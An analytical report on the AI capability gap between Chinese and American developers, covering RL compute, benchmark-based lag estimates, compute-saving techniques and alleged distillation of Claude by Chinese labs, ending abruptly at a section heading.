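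The 2026 evidence covers the results of RL better than the resources it requires. Meta reported in April that its Muse Spark model's training scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. DeepSeek reported continued gains from longer RL in V4.1-Flash. That training also needed millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments where agents can carry out tasks) running at once.

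V4.1-Flash shows how much a developer can improve a model without more pretraining compute. It has 16 billion parameters active when it generates text and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half as much as V4-Pro's. It still scored higher than V4-Pro on DeepSWE (74.2% to 62.7%) and Terminal-Bench 3.0 (30.0% to 11.8%). DeepSeek says it used no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all the post-training gains to better synthetic data and environments.

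DeepSeek didn't isolate the effect of RL compute, though, and it had also improved the pretraining data. V4-Pro was still slightly ahead on a set of graduate-level science questions. Before either model had any RL, V4-Pro scored much higher on a test of factual knowledge, 55.2% to 42.3%. RL and better data seem to make up for less pretraining more easily in agent tasks than in factual knowledge.

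### Cheap for followers, or expensive for everyone

Early RL required so little compute that OpenAI's advantage in chips made little difference. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, DeepSeek could produce a comparable model by training an existing one with a small amount of additional compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more training compute.

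The same tenfold increase in RL becomes much more expensive as RL grows relative to pretraining:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 9% |
| From 10% to 100% | 82% |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 450% |

Ord concluded from this arithmetic that the period of scaling RL with little extra compute was nearly over, and that large further gains would have to come mostly from inference. The arithmetic is sound, but Ord also assumed that returns to RL were fixed and that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since started falling much faster, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that better pretraining makes RL more productive.

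Suppose DeepSeek wanted to give V4-Pro as much RL as pretraining, measured in FLOP. By a rough calculation, this would take about 12 million B300-hours at 10% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 200 days on the roughly 2,500 Blackwells that may have been used to pretrain the model, or two weeks on the 35,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan project for DeepSeek. Ten times as much RL would take almost five months on those 35,000 B300-equivalents, but less than three days on OpenAI's projected 1.8 million, if OpenAI could use them all at once.

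Long agent tasks require more compute because each attempt takes longer and fewer attempts succeed. Developers also have to create the tasks. For its coding environments, DeepSeek has agents choose a suitable project, build the task and its tests, attempt it several times, and find and repair errors. This process uses inference compute before RL starts.

Some of the extra computing doesn't need restricted chips. DeepSeek runs its sandboxes on general-purpose processors, separately from the GPUs, and fits more than 2,500 on each server. A million sandboxes would need about 400 servers, which is not many for a large developer.

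On balance, the evidence suggests that having more chips gives developers an advantage in speed and breadth in the later stages of RL, but that having fewer is not an absolute barrier. A follower with tens of thousands of modern chips has enough compute for one large RL run, but it has room for far fewer failed runs and can't train on as many kinds of long tasks at once. No published experiment has measured how much this reduces capability, because the largest one used fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek's projected stock could supply in half a day.

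## Benchmark measurements of how far Chinese models trail

Testers can measure how far the leading Chinese models trail American ones by running both on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Using this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

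### How the ECI turns scores into months

Averaging benchmark scores directly would be misleading, because developers take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The ECI uses item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. As scaling01 explains, each model gets one capability number. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise around that point:

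**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

If a benchmark has difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, a model with capability 140 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 73%. Epoch AI's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

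Epoch AI calculates the lag on its index by taking the best Chinese score on each day and finding how long ago the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Kimi K3 scored 157.33 when Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22) was the leading US model until March 5, when GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) replaced it. K3 beat GPT-5.3 Codex but scored more than a point below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag is 4.4 months, counted from March 5. Counting from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex gives 5.3 months.

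The result is sensitive to small differences in scores. If GPT-5.4 Pro had scored a quarter of a point lower, K3 would have counted as matching it, and the first method would have given a lag of 2.8 months. The 90% interval for K3's own score is 154.74 to 159.70, which gives a lag of about three to five months by the same method.

### The lag in 2026

Lags for other recent Chinese models can be calculated the same way from Epoch AI's scores from September 1, 2026. The higher figure for each lag is measured from the release of the US model that the Chinese model matched, and the lower figure from the day a better US model replaced it.

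| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Points behind the best US model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 24 | 149.2 | 12.5 | 6.5–8.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 1 | 147.8 | 14.0 | 9.8–11.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 16 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9–8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | August 2 | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.9–5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August version | August 13 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2–8.0 |

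The best available Chinese model's lag, averaged over every day from January 1 to August 13, was 6.0 months by the first method and 7.4 months by the second. Neither figure is clearly different from the earlier average of seven months. K3 reduced the lag considerably, but the lag in the months before its release was historically ordinary. Developers also differ a lot, with MiniMax about twice as far behind as Moonshot.

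In a separate study, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but this lag is little more than half the one estimated for Chinese models, mostly because the study uses a more lenient rule. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher raises the lag to six months.

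By the same lenient rule, the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and grew slightly in early 2026. K3 came out after the study ended. Forecasts that account for the new US rules are less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

### Tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests, some of them private. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of about two months.

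CAISI also uses item response theory, but it fits a difficulty to every question rather than to each benchmark. It gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not select the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. These are some of the scores for V4-Pro and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier:

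| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract visual puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |

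On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI's estimate and the lower ECI figure largely agree, as both place DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about the level of GPT-5. CAISI's estimate is eight months rather than 6.5 because it starts from GPT-5's release in August 2025, while the lower ECI figure starts from October, when a better model replaced GPT-5.

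CAISI's result for one model is weak evidence of a trend, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took it as a sign of decline. CAISI's next major assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favourable. It found that the June model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, the model was similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. But it scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below V4-Pro, even though Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

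### Where Kimi K3 leads and where it trails

Kimi K3's scores range from first place to far behind the frontier, depending on the test. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cybersecurity or work with very long texts, and none seriously tested advanced mathematics.

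K3 did best in comparisons of web design. Ifeng's *Kimi K3* reports that it scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631 in a front-end coding arena, where people choose between pages made by different models. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons. Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found the two countries close in human-preference rankings, with the top US model 2.7% ahead. These rankings show which answers people like, but voters may miss errors in specialised work, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models.

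Results on long agent tasks are mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Kimi K3* that the model scored 1,543 points on a private benchmark of office work, second to Fable 5's 1,574. Outsiders can't see the test files, so training on the answers is unlikely to explain this result.

K3 was much weaker than the best US models at long cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. On another test, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did in about 20 of 41 cases. The testers had turned off some safeguards on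 the US models, so these results compare the models' abilities rather than what the public versions would do.

K3 also trailed on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. According to scaling01, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, so its lag on harder mathematics was longer than its overall ECI score suggests.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training, in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. 송 (2026), on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 to GPT-6 Astra's 53 and ranked fourth overall. K3 had scored 57 in July, so the index had probably become harder in between, and scores from different months can't be compared directly.

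A high place on this index is also weaker evidence of general capability than a high ECI score. By scaling01's calculation, K3 trailed by about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index, less than a third of its lag on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index. The index is a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness, but K3.1 Pro's two-point lead doesn't show that it has caught up with GPT-6 Astra in general.

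### Why the measures disagree

Easy tests make the gap look small. A model that scores 95% is only three points behind one that scores 98%, but it makes 2.5 times as many errors. A test on which every leading model scores close to 100% can't show which is best. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 99% on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

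This is a reason to be cautious about gaps reported in percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Chinese models probably did improve relative to American ones over this period, as K3's ECI score suggests. But a percentage gap also shrinks when both countries' models approach the top of the scale, and it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising.

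Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, for example by training it on similar problems. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and gives this kind of tuning as a plausible reason. The CAISI scores fit this explanation, since V4-Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench. However, PortBench is also harder for both models, so tuning may account for only part of the difference.

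Inference budgets can also affect benchmark scores. K3 took almost an hour per task on the office-work benchmark and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro is cheaper than Opus 5.5, at $2.11 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, but 송 describes it as slow and long-winded. This kind of inefficiency lowers a model's score on a test with a tight token limit but doesn't show up when limits are generous. CAISI used the same token limits for all models on each of its agent benchmarks. Prompts can affect scores too. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommended.

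Finally, public tests miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had been using it since February 24. From other published scores, scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, well above what K3 scored three months after the announcement. The lags above stay the same, because they are measured from the last US leader that a Chinese model has matched. Mythos Preview matters more for estimating how long Chinese models will take to match today's best US model. If scaling01's trend lines hold, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

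If American companies usually test their models internally for six weeks before release, measuring the lag from internal use instead of release would add six weeks, minus any similar delay in China. Nobody outside the companies knows the typical delay on either side. By mid-August, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten the June score of 162.5 set by Fable 5, a US model, though the trend predicted 164.5 by then. Part of K3's apparent catch-up could therefore reflect a pause in American releases.

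### Why a constant lag can hide a growing difference

A lag of seven months represents more capability when models improve faster. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by six points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. The same lag is therefore worth:

- at 6 points a year: 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 points
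- at 14 points a year: 14 × 7/12 ≈ 8.2 points

The second figure is close to the average eight-point gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models in early 2026. On the example benchmark with a slope of 0.1, if the Chinese model scored 50%, its American rival would score about 59% under the old trend and 69% under the new one.

Other evidence suggests that progress has become faster. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in time horizons by 40% in October 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a person.

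According to scaling01, time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. The American model can handle 3.4-hour tasks when the Chinese model manages one-hour tasks, and 34-hour tasks by the time the Chinese model manages ten-hour tasks. The difference grows from 2.4 hours to 24, even though the lag and the ratio stay the same.

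### Whether the compute gap predicts the lag

The earlier estimate that a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would trail by 5 to 15 months comes from this formula:

**lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly compute growth × yearly efficiency growth)**

A tenfold gap in training compute means a lag of 18 months if frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency doesn't improve, or 11 months if efficiency also triples each year. Both are longer than the average lag on the ECI, so chips seem to matter less than the formula assumes.

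More recent estimates remove much of the discrepancy. Training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, March 2023) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025) in Epoch AI's data. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and the data include no estimates for the leading US models of 2026. Epoch AI's best guess was that efficiency improved 10-fold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold.

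For these newer rates, the table uses compute growth rounded to fourfold. It applies them to three gaps in compute access: the average gap between the top five developers in each country (10-fold), OpenAI and ByteDance (5-fold), and OpenAI and DeepSeek (51-fold).

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Lag with a 5-fold gap | Lag with a 10-fold gap | Lag with a 51-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
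| 4.5× | none | 13 months | 18 months | 31 months |
| 4.5× | 3× | 7 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 4× | 2× | 9 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 4× | 10× | 5 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 4× | 50× | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

At the best-guess rate of efficiency growth, a tenfold compute gap implies a lag of about seven months, very close to the observed average. The short lag is therefore compatible with compute being very important. But the match is partly luck, because plausible rates of efficiency growth give lags of anywhere from 5 to 13 months.

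The implied growth in efficiency depends just as much on which compute gap is used. The ratios in the table are for compute access, and a developer can narrow the gap in training compute by devoting a larger share of its chips to one run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used at least 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which it roughly matched 8.5 months later. This implies that efficiency grew about 15-fold a year. The implied rate would be lower if V4-Pro's figure included reinforcement learning, which it leaves out.

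The measured gap depends heavily on which two models are compared. Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of Grok 4 on the ECI four months after Grok 4's release, using less than 1% of Grok 4's estimated training compute. This probably reflects Grok 4's inefficiency, or uncertainty in its compute estimate, more than progress across the field.

Moonshot's training compute has grown about as fast as the formula assumes. K3 used roughly three to seven times as much pretraining compute as Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2 a year earlier. DeepSeek's training compute has grown more slowly. This fits the ECI results, in which Moonshot is closer to the frontier than DeepSeek, but two developers are too few to establish that compute growth explains the difference.

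Another assumption is that both sides get new methods at the same time. Under the best guess for efficiency, the predicted lag for a tenfold compute gap would rise from about seven months to nine if Chinese developers learned of each improvement three months late. Learning from American models could shorten the lag by giving a Chinese developer more capability than its own compute would provide.

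If efficiency grows only threefold a year, the predicted lag of 11 months is about four months longer than the average lag and about six months longer than K3's. Chinese developers would need some other advantage to make up the difference, such as more efficient training methods or distillation from American models.

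## Evidence on efficiency, copying and distillation as substitutes for chips

A developer with few chips can try to compensate by inventing more efficient methods, copying other developers' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether each approach helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If a new method doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold compute gap stays the same.

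### Three techniques that save compute

DeepSeek is known for combining mixture of experts, compressed attention memory and low-precision training. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In each of these layers in DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight of 256 experts, and the model also uses one additional expert for every token.

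The size of the saving depends on the comparison. V3 does about an eighteenth as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, but that model would probably be more capable. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 2× over ordinary transformers is a fairer measure. DeepSeek reported a similar saving in May 2024. Training its V2 model took 42.5% fewer chip-hours per trillion tokens than training its older 67-billion-parameter model, and V2 performed better.

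Compressed attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. To write each new token, a model uses lists of numbers, called keys and values, stored for every earlier token. V3 stores a much shorter list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 without compression. For a text of 100,000 tokens, at 16 bits per number, the memory needed falls from about 400 gigabytes to 7.

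Few developers would store the full 400 gigabytes, though, because older methods also shrink this memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses one of them, would need about 52 gigabytes for the same text. Compression helps most with inference and RL, where memory is often the limit, and much less with pretraining.

Low-precision training uses fewer bits for each number. DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications in 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast as 16-bit on an H800, and kept higher precision for the steps most sensitive to rounding errors. In its tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. The total saving is less than twofold because only part of the work is in 8-bit precision.

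American developers can use all of these techniques. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts language models by 2017, long before DeepSeek existed. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*), so American engineers can study the details. A little over three months after V3's release, Meta announced its Llama 4 mixture-of-experts models, the largest of which it was training in 8-bit precision. Low precision may even favour developers with more money and better chip access, because among Nvidia's chips, only Hopper and later generations support the 8-bit floating-point numbers used in training, and only Blackwell and later ones support the 4-bit kind.

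These techniques therefore don't pass Epoch AI's test, but Chinese developers could still gain an advantage if they kept finding new ones faster than American developers. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to look, and a failed experiment wastes less when the training run is small. Epoch AI thinks American developers are more likely to find new techniques faster, because testing ideas takes compute and American companies can pay more for talent. It estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

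Epoch AI also points out that Google and OpenAI developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two were developed before DeepSeek existed.

### How quickly others followed o1

Reasoning models are the best example of developers catching up by copying a method. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but hid the model's full reasoning and published little about its training. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks later, and Alibaba followed within days. Google released one in December, DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February.

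Release dates understate OpenAI's lead, because it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. They also don't show when a rival first got the method to work. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic got it working about two weeks after the announcement.

OpenAI's most valuable disclosure may have been that the method worked, because other developers then knew where to put their effort. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's system scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

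Copying lets a follower skip much of the search for methods that work, but Google and Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek then described R1's training in far more detail than OpenAI had for o1, so American developers could learn from R1. Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge in both directions.

Copying also takes time and compute. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, so copying hadn't freed them from experiments. o1 was unusually easy to copy because early RL needed so little compute. A method that needed tens of thousands of chips for months would be much harder to copy.

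### What a student model learns from a stronger one

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the original version, from 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal all these probabilities, so their rivals instead collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning.

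DeepSeek tested how much a student model can learn this way. While making R1, it collected about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens), most of them worked solutions. It then trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them, without any RL. The table gives their scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The pretraining compute for the Qwen models is estimated from the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported.

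| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

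The 14-billion-parameter student came within about ten points of R1 on AIME with less than half the pretraining compute. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics but scored little above the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA, so distillation evidently can't transfer all of a large model's knowledge to a small one.

The largest student needed as much pretraining as R1, so distillation saved compute only after pretraining. DeepSeek also tried RL directly on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached only 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. One pass over the 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of the model's pretraining compute. For a follower with a good teacher, distillation can therefore take much less compute than learning by trial and error.

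Epoch AI compared the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with ordinary models that had the same scores. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach those scores several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. The gap between these estimates is a reason not to rely on either. Epoch AI describes the experiment as distillation from full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on written examples, which is closer to what a rival could do with a commercial model. The remaining difference from that situation is that R1 shows its reasoning in full, while most leading American models hide theirs.

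The evidence on broader abilities is thinner. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit. The figure also leaves out the compute for generating synthetic data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, puts that at millions of chip-hours in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

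OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from, judging by their speed. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests that depend on factual knowledge.

### The allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, payment patterns and other technical records, and says it traced some to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

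Anthropic published much larger numbers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
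| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The September report also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. The totals may therefore include exchanges that never became training data.

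Anthropic's counts have also changed. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The later figure is five times as large for a period only one month later. July traffic could explain part of the increase, and better detection the rest.

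Anthropic's records are not public, and the company competes with those it accuses and supports export controls. But it gives specific dates, account numbers and methods, which would be risky to invent. US agencies have made similar accusations.

Most Chinese responses address the later accusations. Beijing maintains that its AI industry progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told the state-run Global Times that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

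The sharpest dispute is about Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public only about two weeks before K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

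Two weeks is far too short to pretrain K3, but it is enough for some late fine-tuning. Training K3 on 4 billion tokens would take about 20 minutes on 2,500 Blackwells at 35% utilization. Collecting the data could also be quick, since Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability, but the timing doesn't rule out its use. Anthropic's September report gives the accusation little support. In it, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at the older Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions is Zhipu's.

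### How much distillation helped

US security agencies give distillation the most weight. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which are evidence of the companies' effort but don't measure how much their models improved.

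The advisory also lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but all three came out months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't explain how DeepSeek built the originals.

Lambert is more sceptical. He estimates that the exchanges alleged in February against Moonshot and MiniMax came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumes, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion used to train the distilled Qwen models. DeepSeek also used some of the exchanges for grading and other tasks, so the amounts aren't directly comparable. It would be hard to call the 12 million exchanges alleged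 in July negligible.

Lambert's other objections don't depend on the counts. Adding a teacher's answers to a training programme sometimes makes the student worse, so using them well is itself a research problem. More importantly, a developer that wants the best results still needs large-scale RL on its own model's attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. He concludes that distillation helps but is not a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining.

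Interconnects also describes distillation as a way for a company short of chips to get more compute, since the teacher runs on someone else's hardware. The compute gained this way is small. If Claude had as many active parameters as K3, writing 160 billion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could do in about two days at 10% utilization. A company that distills mainly benefits from the research and training that made the teacher good.

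Because of that benefit, distillation at least partly passes Epoch AI's test. American developers also distil their own models, and they can use unreleased ones as teachers. But only developers behind the leader can learn from a stronger outside model. This advantage should shrink as a follower's model gets closer to its teacher in capability.

### Restrictions since February 2026

Developers had begun hiding their models' reasoning before the allegations. According to Interconnects, Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably because of distillation. In an Anthropic experiment, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, as reported by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The student trained on summaries failed about 44% more often but still did well, which suggests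 that hiding reasoning makes distillation less valuable but still useful.

Anthropic has since begun sharing information about suspicious accounts with other companies, demanding proof of identity from some users, and running software that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Since the end of August, it has also stopped new accounts using certain models from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning, because distillers often made such edits to expose the reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic extended the rule to all accounts that access the models through its programming interface.

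Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates the resulting fall in harvested data at around 90 to 99%, based on early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the reduction is in reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and a distiller can move to another company's model. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu made such a move when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

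Defences against distillation also cost companies revenue. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and losses like this give other companies a reason to do less. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US can stop distillation. Lambert likewise expects it to be harder to restrict than chip sales, because a company that sells access to its model has to show customers the model's answers.

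### Whether these methods can close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and that original research and copying don't help one side much more than the other. It calls this a weak guess. The savings it cites are in different units (tokens, parameters and pretraining compute), and some come from only one or two benchmarks. The most useful test would be to train the same large model with and without a rival's outputs, but nobody has published one.

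ByteDance offers a rough comparison with other Chinese developers. Its founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, accepting that this would slow progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance also has far more chips than the other developers, so differences between their models can't be attributed to distillation alone.

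If efficiency grows threefold a year, a twofold saving in compute would shrink a tenfold gap to an effective fivefold one and cut the predicted lag from 11 months to the observed seven. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, no saving is needed to explain the observed lag. The short lag is therefore not evidence that distillation replaced most of the missing chips.

### The case for a lasting Chinese advantage

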